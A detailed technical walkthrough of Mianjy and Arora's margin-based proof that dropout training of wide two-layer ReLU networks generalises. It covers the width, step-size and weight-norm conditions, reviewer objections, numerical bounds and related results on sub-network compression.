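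**Flips acting on W_1.** The features of a unit change only if the unit flips between active and inactive on x_t. Its value w_r·x_t has changed by at most D, so a unit can have flipped only if its starting value lies between −D and D. That value is a standard Gaussian variable, which lands in this range with probability at most 0.8D. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent, bounded terms strays from its mean. It shows that the number of units that could have flipped is at most

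mD + √( m ln(3T/δ)/2 ).

This count uses only W_1 and x_t, which are independent of each other. Counting flips directly would involve W_t, which depends in a complicated way on all the earlier examples and masks. Each flipped unit had a starting value of at most D in size, so it changes the second term by at most D/√m.

**Margin of V.** The third term is λ times an average of m independent numbers between −1 and 1. Their expected value is at least γ by the margin assumption, which already includes the mask. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average is unlikely to fall far below γ.

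Each row of V has length at most 1/√m, so each flipped unit changes ⟨Δ_t, V⟩ by at most 1/m. The total change is therefore at most the fraction of units that could have flipped.

The width condition m ≥ 2401λ²/γ⁶ then turns each bound into a simple expression in λ and γ:

| Term | Lower bound | With the width condition |
|---|---|---|
| Output at initialisation | −√(2 ln(6T/δ)) | unchanged |
| Flips acting on W_1 | −√m D² − D√(ln(3T/δ)/2) | −λγ/2 |
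| Margin of V | λγ − λ√(2 ln(3T/δ)/m) | λγ − λγ²/7 |
| Flips acting on V | −λD − λ√(ln(3T/δ)/(2m)) | −λγ²/7 |

The last two rows add up to λγ − 2λγ²/7, which is at least 5λγ/7 because γ is at most 1. Subtracting λγ/2 for the flips acting on W_1 leaves 3λγ/14, and so

y_t⟨∇g_t(W_t), U⟩ ≥ −√(2 ln(6T/δ)) + 3λγ/14.

With a suitable choice of δ, the square-root part of λ is √(44 ln(6T/δ))/γ, which is just large enough to cancel the output at initialisation. The other part, (5/γ) ln(2ηT), contributes (15/14) ln(2ηT) to the competitor's margin, so that margin is at least ln(2ηT) at every step.

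Its linearised loss is then at most about 1.44/(2ηT). Mianjy and Arora state the weaker bound λ²/(2ηT), where λ² is always above 300. Their looser bound still holds despite a small error in their proof, which uses the inequality log(1 + s) ≤ s. This is true for natural logarithms, but in base 2 the right-hand side must be multiplied by 1.44.

With the paper's bound, the regret inequality gives an average training loss of at most λ²/(ηT) + λ²/(ηT) = 2λ²/(ηT). Nearly all of this comes from the distance between W_1 and U, because the competitor's true contribution is negligible.

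### Why no unit moves far

The argument so far assumed that every row stays within 7λ/(2γ√m) of its starting value. Mianjy and Arora prove this by induction. The claim holds at t = 1 because no row has moved yet. For the inductive step, they assume it holds up to step t.

Let Q_k = −ℓ′(y_k g_k(W_k)) be the steepness of the loss at step k. It works as a soft count of mistakes: it is close to 1.44 when the sub-network is badly wrong, and close to 0 when the sub-network is right with room to spare. Step k moves each row by at most ηQ_k/√m, so after t steps no row has moved further than

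(η/√m) Σ Q_k, summed over k = 1, …, t.

Bounding every Q_k by 1.44 would let this grow in proportion to t, and the network would have to get much wider as training got longer. The margin gives a far better bound. At each of these steps y_k⟨∇g_k(W_k), V⟩ is at least 5γ/7, from the last two rows of the table. Multiplying each Q_k by this quantity and dividing by 5γ/7 can therefore only increase the sum:

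η Σ Q_k ≤ (7/(5γ)) Σ ηQ_k y_k⟨∇g_k(W_k), V⟩ = (7/(5γ)) ⟨W_{t+1} − W_1, V⟩.

The equality holds because ηQ_k y_k∇g_k(W_k) is exactly the change in the weights at step k. The changes add up to the total displacement, and the sum of gradients has become a telescoping sum. (The max-norm constraint would break the equality if it were active. But the width condition makes 7λ/(2γ√m) at most γ²/14, which is far too little movement for any row to reach the cap.)

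It remains to bound the displacement along V. Since W_{t+1} − W_1 equals (W_{t+1} − U) + λV, its inner product with V is at most ‖W_{t+1} − U‖ + λ. The regret inequality, stopped after t steps and with the distance kept, gives

‖W_{t+1} − U‖² ≤ λ² + 2ηt · λ²/(2ηT) ≤ 2λ².

So η Σ Q_k is at most 7(1 + √2)λ/(5γ) ≈ 3.38λ/γ. Each row has therefore moved at most 3.38λ/(γ√m), within the allowed 3.5λ/(γ√m), and the induction holds. The induction steps don't increase the probability of failure, because the random events the table depends on involve only the initial weights, the examples and the masks.

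This is Novikoff's argument with a soft number of mistakes, η Σ Q_k, in place of the actual number. Each unit increase in η Σ Q_k moves the weights at least 5γ/7 along V, but the weights stay within √2·λ of U. So η Σ Q_k is bounded, up to logarithms, however long training runs.

Ji and Telgarsky introduced this step to reduce the width. Earlier proofs bounded Σ Q_k by √t times the square root of Σ Q_k², and the factor √t made the required width grow polynomially as the target error shrank. Telgarsky later showed that the rows don't have to stay so close to their starting values. His perceptron-style proof for stochastic gradient descent without dropout allows the weights as a whole to move by an amount of order √m, whereas in Mianjy and Arora's proof they move by at most about 2.4λ.

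### From training losses to test error

The argument so far bounds the losses of sub-networks on training examples, with probability at least 1 − δ, but the theorem is about the expected test error of the full network.

To bound the expectation, the proof also has to bound the contribution of the unlucky cases. The linearised loss of U is at most 2c√m, because the rows of U have length at most c and each unit's block of gradient features has length at most 1/√m. Setting δ = 1/(4ηc√m T) makes the contribution of the unlucky cases at most 1/(2ηT). This choice also explains the expression 24ηc√m T² in λ, which equals 6T/δ. The expected linearised loss is then at most λ²/(ηT), and the expected average loss of the sub-networks is at most 3λ²/(ηT), slightly better than the theorem's 4λ²/(ηT).

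Next comes the change from sub-networks to the full network. The rescaled full network outputs the mean of the sub-networks' outputs, and the loss is convex. By Jensen's inequality, which says that a convex function of a mean is at most the mean of the function,

ℓ(y_t f(x_t; qW_t)) ≤ E[L_t(W_t)],

where the expectation is over the mask at step t, with W_t and the example held fixed. For instance, suppose that there are two equally likely sub-networks, one wrong with z = −1 and the other right with z = 5. Their losses are 1.89 and 0.01, with an average of 0.95. The full network has z = 2 and a loss of only 0.18. Averaging the outputs can't make the loss worse than the average loss, and it can make it much better.

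The final step uses the fact that every example is new when training reaches it. The weights W_t depend on the first t − 1 examples and masks, but not on (x_t, y_t). Given W_t, the expected loss of the full network on (x_t, y_t) is therefore its expected loss on fresh data, which is at least its test error. Chaining the inequalities gives

(1/T) Σ E[R(qW_t)] ≤ (1/T) Σ E[L_t(W_t)] ≤ 4λ²/(ηT).

The bound contains no measure of the network's capacity, because there is no gap between training and test loss to control. However, the theorem covers only one pass over the data, because in a second pass W_t would already depend on x_t and the last step of the proof would fail.

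Ji and Telgarsky end their proof for stochastic gradient descent with a bound that holds with high probability instead of in expectation. With the natural-log loss, the test error is at most twice the expected value of Q_t on fresh data. A concentration inequality for sums of dependent terms shows that, with probability 1 − δ, the sum of these expected values over t is at most 4 Σ Q_t + 4 ln(1/δ). They need no worst-case limit on the loss because Q_t is never more than 1.

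When training reuses its examples, the row-by-row bound on movement also places the trained network in a small class, made up of all networks whose rows lie within ρ = 4λ/(γ√m) of their starting values (the constant 4 comes from Ji and Telgarsky's version). Ji and Telgarsky show that the Rademacher complexity of this class is at most ρ√(m/n) = 4λ/(γ√n), which does not depend on the width m. The resulting bound on test error after gradient descent on n examples is of order 1/(γ²√n), up to logarithms. For networks of depth L, *Optimal Rates* later gave a bound of order L⁶/(γ²n), again up to logarithms, which shrinks with n at the same rate as the bound for a single pass over fresh data. Neither result includes dropout.

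### The reviewer's two objections

One of the four NeurIPS reviewers of Mianjy and Arora's paper thought the step from training loss to test error was a major technical mistake. The reviewer took the proof to mean that the expected test error is at most the expected training error, when test error is usually higher. The reviewer also found no generalisation analysis like Ji and Telgarsky's, which uses Rademacher complexity.

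In a reply that NeurIPS published with the paper, Mianjy and Arora said that the inequality does not involve training error. It uses only the fact that the logistic loss is an upper bound on the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a misclassified example and 0 otherwise. The reviewer then withdrew the objection ("There is no technical mistake") and updated the score.

The withdrawal was right, but the reply leaves out the most important fact. As the paper explains, the proof works because W_t has not yet been trained on (x_t, y_t). The logistic loss bounds the zero-one loss on any example, including one that the network has memorised, but the reviewer's worry would be justified for a memorised example.

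The same reviewer said that the guarantees seemed to hold at initialisation and get worse with each gradient step, and asked whether an algorithm that never changed its weights (W_t = W_1 throughout) would have the same guarantee. Mianjy and Arora replied that such an algorithm would have a constant error, and that the advantage of training appears when they insert the bound on the competitor's loss into the regret inequality.

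The reviewer was right that the lower bound on the competitor's margin is strongest at initialisation and weakens as units flip. With frozen weights no unit flips, so the right-hand side of the regret inequality would be at least as small as before. But the inequality would no longer hold, because its derivation uses the update rule. When the loss of the sub-network is more than twice the competitor's linearised loss, the update reduces the squared distance from the weights to U by at least η times the excess. That squared distance starts at no more than λ² and cannot go below zero, so the total excess is limited. Frozen weights stay at the same distance from U however large the loss is, so nothing limits the total excess.

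Averaged over initialisations, the frozen, untrained network is wrong half the time, whatever the data. This follows from symmetry, because reversing all the signs a_r reverses the network's output, and both sets of signs are equally likely.

The meta-reviewer of Mianjy and Arora's paper asked for more discussion of the assumptions, including the margin and the training of only the hidden layer, but did not question the proof.

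### Does the bound hold for every sequence of masks?

Mianjy and Arora state in their theorem that the bound holds "with probability one over the randomization due to dropout", and the conference version of their paper has the same wording. Taken literally, this means the bound holds for essentially every sequence of masks, with the average taken only over the initialisation and the examples. On a close reading, the proof supports a weaker statement, in which the average is also taken over the masks.

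The difference arises in Lemma B.2 of the appendix, which contains the Jensen step. The lemma states that, almost surely,

Σ ℓ(y_t f(x_t; qW_t)) ≤ E[ Σ L_t(W_t) ],

with the expectation on the right taken over all the masks. The left-hand side still depends on the masks, because W_t is the result of training with the first t − 1 of them. Jensen's inequality averages over the mask at step t alone. The proof first writes the average over the earlier masks explicitly, and then drops it between one line and the next without a reason. If that average stays in place, the left-hand side becomes E[ Σ ℓ(y_t f(x_t; qW_t)) ] and the lemma is correct.

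The literal version is false whenever q is less than 1 and T is large. With positive probability, every mask in the run is all zeros. In that case no unit receives a gradient, the weights never change, and the expected test error stays at one half, while 4λ²/(ηT) tends to zero as T grows.

Such a run is extremely unlikely, since with 1,000 hidden units and q = 0.5, even a single all-zero mask has probability 2^(−1000). The rest of the proof needs no change if E[R(qW_t)] includes the average over masks. By Markov's inequality, the corrected theorem also implies that a randomly drawn mask sequence has at most a one in ten chance of having an average test error, in expectation over initialisation and data, that exceeds ten times the bound.

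## Why does the proof need wide networks, small steps and bounded weights?

Besides the margin, Mianjy and Arora's theorem has three conditions. The width m must be at least 2401λ²/γ⁶, the step size η must be at most ln 2, and each training step must cap the length of every hidden unit's weight vector at c. The width condition is by far the most demanding. The limit on the step size is mild, and the proof does not need the cap.

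### Width

The width condition limits the effect of units flipping between active and inactive during training. The proof compares the trained weights with the competitor U = W_1 + λV, where V separates the data in the features at initialisation. Flips change those features and can reduce the competitor's margin.

Suppose that no unit's weights move further than D = 7λ/(2γ√m). At most about mD units can then flip on a given input, and each changes the contribution of W_1 to the competitor's margin by at most D/√m. The total change is at most

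√m D² = 49λ²/(4γ²√m).

The proof allows a loss of λγ/4 here, so the width must satisfy 49λ²/(4γ²√m) ≤ λγ/4. This gives √m ≥ 49λ/γ³, or m ≥ 2401λ²/γ⁶. Random variation in the number of flips adds at most another λγ/4 to the loss, provided that m ≥ 98 ln(3T/δ)/γ⁴, which is a much weaker requirement. Ji and Telgarsky have 4096 instead of 2401 because they round the constant in D up to 4, which turns 49 into 64.

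Since λ is itself proportional to 1/γ, up to logarithms, the required width grows as γ⁻⁸. Halving the margin multiplies it by 256. The eighth power comes entirely from the flips acting on W_1, as the other parts of the proof need much less:

| What the proof needs | Width, up to constants and logarithms |
|---|---|
| V keeps most of its margin at finite width | γ⁻² |
| Flips acting on V cost a small share of the margin | γ⁻⁶ |
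| Flips acting on W_1 cost a small share of λγ | γ⁻⁸ |

In a narrower network the regret inequality still holds, but the proof can no longer show that the competitor has a small loss. The inequality may then be too weak to be useful, though training may still succeed.

Dropout makes the condition harder to meet. Because γ = qΓ, where Γ is the margin without a mask, the proof requires 256 times as much width at q = 0.5 as it does for the same data without dropout. Part of that factor arises because the proof's bounds are loose. They count the loss from every flipped unit, although the mask removes a fraction 1 − q of them, and they allow for every unit moving at every step, although a switched-off unit does not move.

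### How much width is unavoidable?

Some dependence on the margin is unavoidable for this kind of proof. Ji and Telgarsky show this with the noisy 2-XOR data, in which two coordinates determine the label and the other d − 2 are noise. They take four inputs, two from each class, that share the same noise coordinates. Whether a random unit is active on one of these inputs depends on a noise term plus or minus one of the unit's first two weights. The noise term is typically √(d − 2) times larger than the weight, so the unit is usually active on all four inputs or on none. The probability that it is active on only some of them is less than 2/√(d − 2).

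With at most √(d − 2)/4 units and d ≥ 20, the probability that no unit distinguishes the four inputs is therefore at least 1/2. Their gradient features are then linear functions of the inputs, and no linear classifier separates XOR. A dropout mask cannot help, because it only removes units. For d = 1,602, the result covers networks of up to 10 units. Since the margin on these data is of order 1/d, the width must be at least of order γ^(−1/2) for the features at initialisation to separate the classes. Ji and Telgarsky note that gradient descent might still succeed in a narrower network, but a proof would have to work outside the lazy regime.

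*Bounding the Width of Neural Networks via Coupled Initialization* gives a lower bound on width that doesn't depend on the method of proof. The example has n points spaced evenly around a circle with alternating labels, so the margin γ is of order 1/n. Moving the input around a square instead of the circle keeps the labels in the same order and makes the output of a two-layer ReLU network piecewise linear. The output can bend only at the square's corners and where a unit switches on or off, which happens at most twice per unit. Any three neighbouring points with labels +, −, + need a bend between them. A network with far fewer than 1/γ units therefore misclassifies a constant fraction of the points, however it is trained, with or without dropout.

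So the width has to grow with 1/γ in the worst case, but the power can be much lower than eight. The same paper reduces it to two for gradient descent without dropout, where the width is of order γ⁻² ln n for n examples, and states that the improvement extends to stochastic gradient descent. With the paired initialisation described earlier, the initial output is zero whatever the size of the starting weights. The weights can therefore start large enough, relative to how far training moves them, that no unit flips. Only the first row of the table above then remains, and at γ = 0.1 Hoeffding's inequality requires a few tens of thousands of units.

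For this choice of V the power of two cannot be improved, because on the circle data a narrower network loses the separation with constant probability. The result allows a smaller width, but only by making training even lazier, because a network with no flips is exactly linear in its weights throughout training.

Dropout masks each unit independently, so it can drop one unit of a pair and keep the other, and the two then no longer cancel. The initial output of a sub-network has a standard deviation of √(q(1 − q)/2) with pairing and √(q/2) without it. At q = 0.5 these are 0.35 and 0.5, so pairing reduces the standard deviation by less than a third. Both grow in proportion to the starting weights, so large starting weights would make the initial output much larger than the competitor's margin. Dropping both units of a pair together would restore the cancellation, but that would no longer be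 ordinary dropout.

### Step size

The proof needs the condition η ≤ ln 2 mainly in the regret inequality, where it keeps the squared-gradient term small enough to absorb. Mianjy and Arora also use it to check that the first step moves no unit too far, but much larger steps would pass that check. The value ln 2 comes from the base-2 logistic loss, whose slope is at most 1/ln 2. With natural logarithms, the maximum slope is 1 and the condition becomes η ≤ 1. The two conditions are equivalent because the base-2 loss is the natural loss divided by ln 2, so a step of size η on the base-2 loss equals a step of size η/ln 2 on the natural loss.

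Somewhat larger steps would only worsen the constants. In natural units, a step size η between 1 and 2 leaves a coefficient of 2 − η in front of the training loss, and the argument breaks down only when η reaches 2. Even this limit is pessimistic, because the proof bounds the squared length of the network's gradient by 1. The actual squared length is the share of units that are both active and kept by the mask, which is about q/2 in a wide network, so at q = 0.5 the argument would work with steps about four times as large.

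The limit on the step size η is a constant that doesn't depend on the network's width or the length of training, so the phrase "small steps" is a little misleading. There is no reason to go far below this limit, because the error bound 4λ²/(ηT) is roughly proportional to 1/η and so grows as the steps shrink.

Stability proofs, which compare two training runs on data sets that differ in one example, restrict the step size much more. For non-convex losses they usually need steps that shrink like 1/t. In *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks*, Ma, Sui and colleagues (2026) explain that the distance between the two runs can grow by a factor of 1 + βη_t at step t, where β measures the curvature of the loss. The product of these factors stays polynomial in T only if the step sizes add up to about ln T. Ma, Sui and colleagues relax the requirement to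 1/√t for some networks. The margin proof avoids the problem because it compares a single run with a fixed competitor.

Step size can also change how dropout affects a wide network outside the lazy regime. Chizat, Marion and Yesbay (2025), in *Phase Diagram of Dropout for Two-Layer Neural Networks in the Mean-Field Regime*, found five limiting behaviours, depending on the relative sizes of the dropout rate, step size and width. In their setting, dropout's familiar effect as a penalty on the weights persists in the limit only if the step size is of order 1/m. In the margin proof, by contrast, the step size η affects only the speed of training.

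### Weight norms

Mianjy and Arora describe the max-norm constraint as essential to their bound on the expected error. The expected error is an average over all training runs, including rare ones where the concentration arguments fail and the logistic loss could in principle be very large. Ji and Telgarsky don't need the constraint because their bound holds only with high probability and can exclude those runs.

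The theorem holds even without the cap on the trained weights W_t, with c as only a number inside a logarithm. The proof needs an upper bound on the linearised loss of the competitor U, and this bound depends only on the lengths of the gradient blocks and of the rows of U. The gradient blocks have length at most 1/√m whatever the size of W_t, because the trained weights affect them only by determining which units are active. The rows of U are short because the initial weights are short and V adds at most λ/√m to each row.

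The proof does need a limit on the initial weights. A Gaussian vector can have any length, but with probability at least 1 − 1/m, none of the m rows is longer than √d + 2√(ln m). Mianjy and Arora suggest redrawing the weights if any row exceeds this bound.

The cap does no harm if it is loose enough that the competitor stays within it. With γ = 0.1, d = 784 and T = 10⁸, the rows start with a length of about 28 and the cap is 41, while the width condition keeps every row within γ²/14 ≈ 0.0007 of its starting value on a typical run. Mianjy and Arora call the projection "virtually inactive". A cap that never acts cannot affect the error, so the theorem cannot explain why dropout worked better with max-norm than without it in the early MNIST experiments of Srivastava and colleagues.

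### Conditions in the background

The proof relies on several other features of the setting, which get less attention than the width.

- All inputs have length 1. This appears in the proofs of Mianjy and Arora but not in the statement of their theorem. It is mostly a convenience. *Bounding the Width of Neural Networks via Coupled Initialization* points out that lengths between two positive constants change only the constants, and that one can also rescale the inputs and add a coordinate that brings each one to length 1.
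- The hidden weights start as Gaussian draws. The margin assumption averages over the same distribution, and the count of possible flips needs few units to start close to zero. The random output signs keep the initial output small.
- Training changes only the hidden layer, and there is only one. The exact identity behind the regret inequality depends on this. It would also hold for some other activation functions, such as the leaky ReLU, but deeper networks need an approximate version and more width.
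- There are two classes. Ji and Telgarsky list other tasks, such as regression, as an open problem for their method.
- Each example is new when training reaches it. Without this condition, the proof would need a separate bound on the generalisation gap.

### The bound in numbers

Suppose γ = 0.1, η = ln 2 and d = 784, the number of pixels in an MNIST image. The margin is hypothetical, because nobody has measured it for MNIST. Since λ and m depend on each other, the table uses the smallest width that satisfies the condition.

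| Steps T | λ | Bound on average test error | Width m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁷ | 1,322 | 1.01 | 4.2 × 10¹⁵ |
| 10⁸ | 1,457 | 0.123 | 5.1 × 10¹⁵ |
| 10⁹ | 1,592 | 0.015 | 6.1 × 10¹⁵ |

After 10 million steps, the bound on the error rate is still above 100%, so every possible error rate satisfies it. The bound falls below 50%, the error rate of a coin toss, at about 22 million steps, and reaches about 12% by 100 million. Each step uses a new example, so 100 million steps would require more than 1,600 times the 60,000 images in the MNIST training set.

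The width is the bigger obstacle. A hidden layer of 5 × 10¹⁵ units has 4 × 10¹⁸ weights, while the widest layer in Mianjy and Arora's experiments has 250,000 units. Training for longer barely changes the required width, which depends on T only through logarithms. A larger margin reduces the width more, but even the largest possible margin at q = 0.5, which is 0.25, requires about 2.7 × 10¹² units at T = 10⁷. For the 2-XOR data with d = 100 and q = 0.5, the separator from Ji and Telgarsky's paper has a margin of about 0.0011, and the required width exceeds 10³¹ units.

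Tighter constants would greatly improve the error bound. The competitor's true loss is negligible, so the 4 in 4λ²/(ηT) could be almost 1. The proof also rounds generously when bounding the effect of flips, which makes λ several times larger than necessary. Without this rounding, the same argument at T = 10⁸ gives an error below 0.5% with about 2 × 10¹³ units. The error bound would then be informative, but the width would still be far too large to be practical unless it depended on a smaller power of 1/γ.

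### Margin proofs without dropout

The width condition compares well with those in earlier results. The next table shows how the required width and sample size grow as the target test error ε shrinks, for a fixed margin. Ji and Telgarsky report the figures for the earlier proofs, which come from three 2019 papers, one by Nitanda and Suzuki and two by Yuan Cao and Quanquan Gu. Cao and Gu assume a margin in the features of the output layer instead of the hidden layer. The table omits constants and, for the sample sizes, logarithms.

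| Proof | Setting | Width | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitanda and Suzuki | Gradient descent, two layers, smooth activation | 1/ε² | 1/ε⁴ |
| Cao and Gu | Gradient descent, deep ReLU network | 1/ε¹⁴ | 1/ε⁴ |
| Cao and Gu | Stochastic gradient descent, deep ReLU network | 1/ε¹⁴ | 1/ε² |
| Ji and Telgarsky | Gradient descent, two-layer ReLU network | powers of ln(1/ε) | 1/ε² |
| Ji and Telgarsky | Stochastic gradient descent, two-layer ReLU network | powers of ln(1/ε) | 1/ε |
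| Mianjy and Arora | The same, with dropout | powers of ln(1/ε) | 1/ε |

For an error of 1%, a width of 1/ε¹⁴ is 10²⁸. In the later proofs, the width depends almost entirely on the margin rather than the target error. Dropout leaves the rates in the last two columns unchanged but reduces the margin from Γ to qΓ. At q = 0.5, this multiplies the number of examples needed by about four and the width by 256.

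Since 2023, work on plain gradient descent has mostly improved the dependence on the sample size n and on depth. *Generalization and Stability of Interpolating Neural Networks with Minimal Width* showed that a width of order ln⁴ n is enough for a generalisation rate of 1/n, compared with 1/√n in Ji and Telgarsky's main bound for gradient descent. The proof of the 1/n rate needs a smooth activation function. According to *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification*, a 2026 paper by Yunwen Lei and colleagues reaches the same rate for two-layer ReLU networks. That paper also has "minimal width" in its title, but the width it needs still grows as γ⁻⁸.

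For deeper networks the powers can be higher. In *Sharper Guarantees for Learning Neural Network Classifiers with Gradient Methods*, the width for L layers grows as (1/γ)^(6L+4), which is 10¹⁶ for γ = 0.1 and L = 2. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* brings the width back to γ⁻⁸ at every depth, multiplied by L¹⁶. The paper's comparison table lists that width beside its test-error rate of L⁶/(γ²n), but the theorem that proves the rate requires a width larger by a further factor of n³d. For 10,000 examples, n³ alone is 10¹². It is an open problem whether a width that grows only logarithmically with n would be enough for deep networks.

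The same paper also weakens the margin condition. Its general theorem needs only some reference network near the initial weights with a small loss, so a few examples on the wrong side don't rule out a bound. This again requires a wider network. The required width grows with the fourth power of a quantity that includes n times the reference network's training loss. If that loss stays fixed as n grows, the required width grows as n⁷.

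An experiment in that paper suggests that much narrower networks are enough in practice. Two-layer networks of 128 units, trained on 2-XOR data by gradient descent without dropout, had a test error of about 0.15d²/n. This matches the predicted rate of 1/(γ²n), because γ is of order 1/d. For d = 6, the separator described earlier has a margin of 0.046, so γ⁻⁸ alone is about 5 × 10¹⁰, and the theory requires networks hundreds of millions of times wider than these. The experiments are small and use artificial data, but they suggest that the width condition reflects the method of proof more than the behaviour of the networks.

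For regression, *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proves that gradient descent and stochastic gradient descent can match the best rates of kernel methods. The proof covers deep ReLU networks whose width is polynomial in depth, sample size and input dimension, and it doesn't assume that the kernel matrix's smallest eigenvalue is positive.

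Nobody seems to have extended any of these improvements to dropout. *Dropout Neural Network Training Viewed from a Percolation Perspective* (2025) reviews known results on the convergence of dropout. For shallow ReLU networks, it cites a result that assumes separable data and lazy training and needs on the order of 1/ε steps, which matches Mianjy and Arora's theorem. The most recent result it mentions, from 2024, concerns the convergence of a broad class of noisy gradient methods that includes dropout. The independent masks are an obstacle to extending the coupled initialisation to dropout. Extending the improved sample-size rates for gradient descent is difficult for a different reason, because the proof would have to handle fresh masks while reusing the same examples, and the single-pass argument avoids that reuse.

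## What do the proofs say about the sub-networks?

So far the bounds have concerned the full network. Mianjy and Arora also bound the error of the sub-networks that dropout trains along the way. Let R(W_t; b_t) be the test error of the sub-network that the mask b_t leaves at step t. Under the same conditions on margin, width and step size, their Theorem 4.2 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

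(1/T) Σ R(W_t; b_t) ≤ 12λ²/(ηT) + 6 ln(1/δ)/T.

The probability is over the initialisation, the examples and the masks, and λ is defined as before. The term with δ is negligible in practice, at about 2 × 10⁻⁷ for δ = 0.05 and T = 10⁸. The other term is three times the bound for the full network. In the earlier example with γ = 0.1, q = 0.5 and T = 10⁸, it is 37%, compared with 12% for the full network.

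Mianjy and Arora describe these as the sub-networks that training visits, but the theorem applies equally to masks that training never used, provided they come from the same distribution. This is because W_t depends only on the earlier masks, so the mask at step t is a random draw independent of W_t.

### Why this bound holds with high probability

The bound for the full network holds only in expectation because its proof uses the logistic loss, which has no upper limit. For the sub-networks, Mianjy and Arora follow Ji and Telgarsky's high-probability argument and instead use the steepness of the loss, which never exceeds 1.44. The steepness on a misclassified example is at least half that limit, so a sub-network's test error is at most 2 ln 2 ≈ 1.39 times its expected steepness on a fresh example.

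As before, Q_t is the steepness on the training example at step t. Let Q̄_t be the expected steepness on a fresh example, with W_t and b_t held fixed. The proof has three steps.

1. The regret inequality bounds the average training loss by 2λ²/(ηT) with high probability. The steepness is never larger than the loss, so the average of Q_t obeys the same bound.
2. The example at step t is new, so Q̄_t − Q_t has mean zero given everything that came before. The running sum of these differences is a martingale, which means that its next change is zero on average whatever its past. An inequality of Beygelzimer and colleagues from 2011 then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

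 Σ Q̄_t − Σ Q_t ≤ (e − 2) Σ Q̄_t + 1.44 ln(1/δ).

3. Since e − 2 ≈ 0.72 is less than 1, the sum on the right can move to the left, and Σ Q̄_t is at most 3.55 times Σ Q_t + 1.44 ln(1/δ).

The inequality in step 2 uses the variance of the steepness, which is small when the steepness is usually close to zero, so the sum varies little. A cruder inequality that used only the upper bound of 1.44 would add an error of order 1/√T to the average, and the 1/T rate would be lost.

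Multiplying by 1.39 gives a bound of 9.8λ²/(ηT) + 7.1 ln(1/δ)/T. The published bound has 12 and 6 in place of 9.8 and 7.1. The 6 is too small because the last lines of the proof omit a factor of 1/ln 2, but the 12 is large enough to compensate for any δ of practical interest.

The same method does not work for the full network. The step from the sub-networks to the full network uses Jensen's inequality, which needs a convex function, and the steepness is not convex. Suppose that three quarters of the sub-networks are right with z = 1 and the rest are wrong with z = −5. The mean is −0.5, so the full network is wrong although most of its sub-networks are right. Unlike the loss, the steepness levels off as z falls, so it does not fully reflect how badly the minority is wrong.

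### Does dropout compress the network?

A sub-network has qm active units on average. Mianjy and Arora note that, with probability at least 1 − δ, none of the T sub-networks has more than

qm + √(2m ln(T/δ))

active units. For 250,000 units, q = 0.5, δ = 0.05 and about 23,000 steps, this is 125,000 plus roughly 2,600. They conclude that dropout "implicitly compresses the network", and recommend the highest dropout rate that the margin assumption allows, since it gives more compression with the same error guarantee. One reviewer of Mianjy and Arora's paper connected the result with the lottery ticket hypothesis, according to which a large network contains small sub-networks that could have been trained alone to similar accuracy. But lottery tickets are special sub-networks that someone has to search for, whereas Theorem 4.2 is about random ones.

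The guarantee is the same at every admissible dropout rate only if γ is fixed. For given data, however, γ = qΓ, where Γ is the margin without a mask, so the smallest permitted width of the full network scales as q⁻⁸, up to logarithms. The sub-network keeps a fraction q of those units, so the smallest sub-network width covered by the guarantee scales as q⁻⁷.

The table shows this for data with Γ = 0.2, again with T = 10⁸, η = ln 2 and d = 784.

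| Keep probability q | Margin γ | Smallest width m | Sub-network width qm | Bound on average sub-network error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no dropout) | 0.2 | 2.0 × 10¹³ | 2.0 × 10¹³ | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 5.1 × 10¹⁵ | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ | 0.37 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 8.0 × 10¹⁸ | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | 2.4 |

The smallest network with a guarantee is the one trained without dropout. At q = 0.5, the smallest sub-network with a guarantee is about 130 times wider, and at q = 0.2 the error bound exceeds 100%.

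The theorem shows that if a network is wide enough, a random fraction q of its units can classify well on its own. A higher dropout rate leaves fewer units in this sub-network, but it doesn't lower the width that the proof requires. The theorem therefore gives no reason to train a large network with dropout in order to obtain a small one.

### Would the sub-networks work without dropout?

A similar property has also been proved for networks trained without dropout, although the name compression *with dropout* suggests that dropout is what makes the sub-networks good. In *Landscape Connectivity and Dropout Stability of SGD Solutions for Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, Shevchenko and Mondelli (2019) proved it for ordinary stochastic gradient descent. They remove all but k units of a trained two-layer network, choosing the units independently of the training, and rescale the rest. The expected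 squared loss on fresh data changes by at most order √(ln k/k), plus a term that goes to zero with the step size. The first term depends on k but not on the original width. The constants are large because they grow exponentially with the cube of the training time.

Their network divides the sum over units by m instead of √m, so its output is an average, and a large random sample of units has nearly the same average. This scaling also takes the network out of the lazy regime. In Mianjy and Arora's network, the mask's noise does not shrink as the network gets wider. The output of a sub-network varies around that of the rescaled full network with a standard deviation of about √(q(1 − q)/2), or 0.35 at q = 0.5. The sub-networks classify well because training pushes the outputs far enough from zero to outweigh this noise.

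The mask noise also disappears during dropout training when the output is an average. Chizat and colleagues showed that, for a fixed keep probability and step size, wide two-layer networks trained with dropout behave as if the full network computed the output and the mask only decided which units to update. *Dropout and Random Gradient Masking Are Asymptotically Equivalent in Large ResNets* (Maass and Chizat, 2026) extends this to residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to its input. With L layers of M units and independent masks, training with dropout differs from masking only the updates by order 1/L + 1/√(LM), up to logarithms. The proof assumes more smoothness than standard layers have. In these limits, a typical sub-network computes almost the same function as the full network, so it generalises equally well simply because the network is large.

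In *A Combinatorial Theory of Dropout*, Dhayalkar (2025) uses PAC-Bayes and graph theory to argue that sub-networks that generalise well form large connected clusters, and that the number of these sub-networks grows exponentially with width. The exponential growth alone is weak evidence that they are special, because the total number of sub-networks also grows exponentially, with 2^m possible masks for m units.

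### The MNIST experiments

Mianjy and Arora tested the compression claim on MNIST. Their network had two convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, with dropout only on the top hidden layer. They varied the width of that layer from 100 to 250,000 units and the dropout rate from 0.1 to 0.9, and trained for 25 passes over the data in batches of 64.

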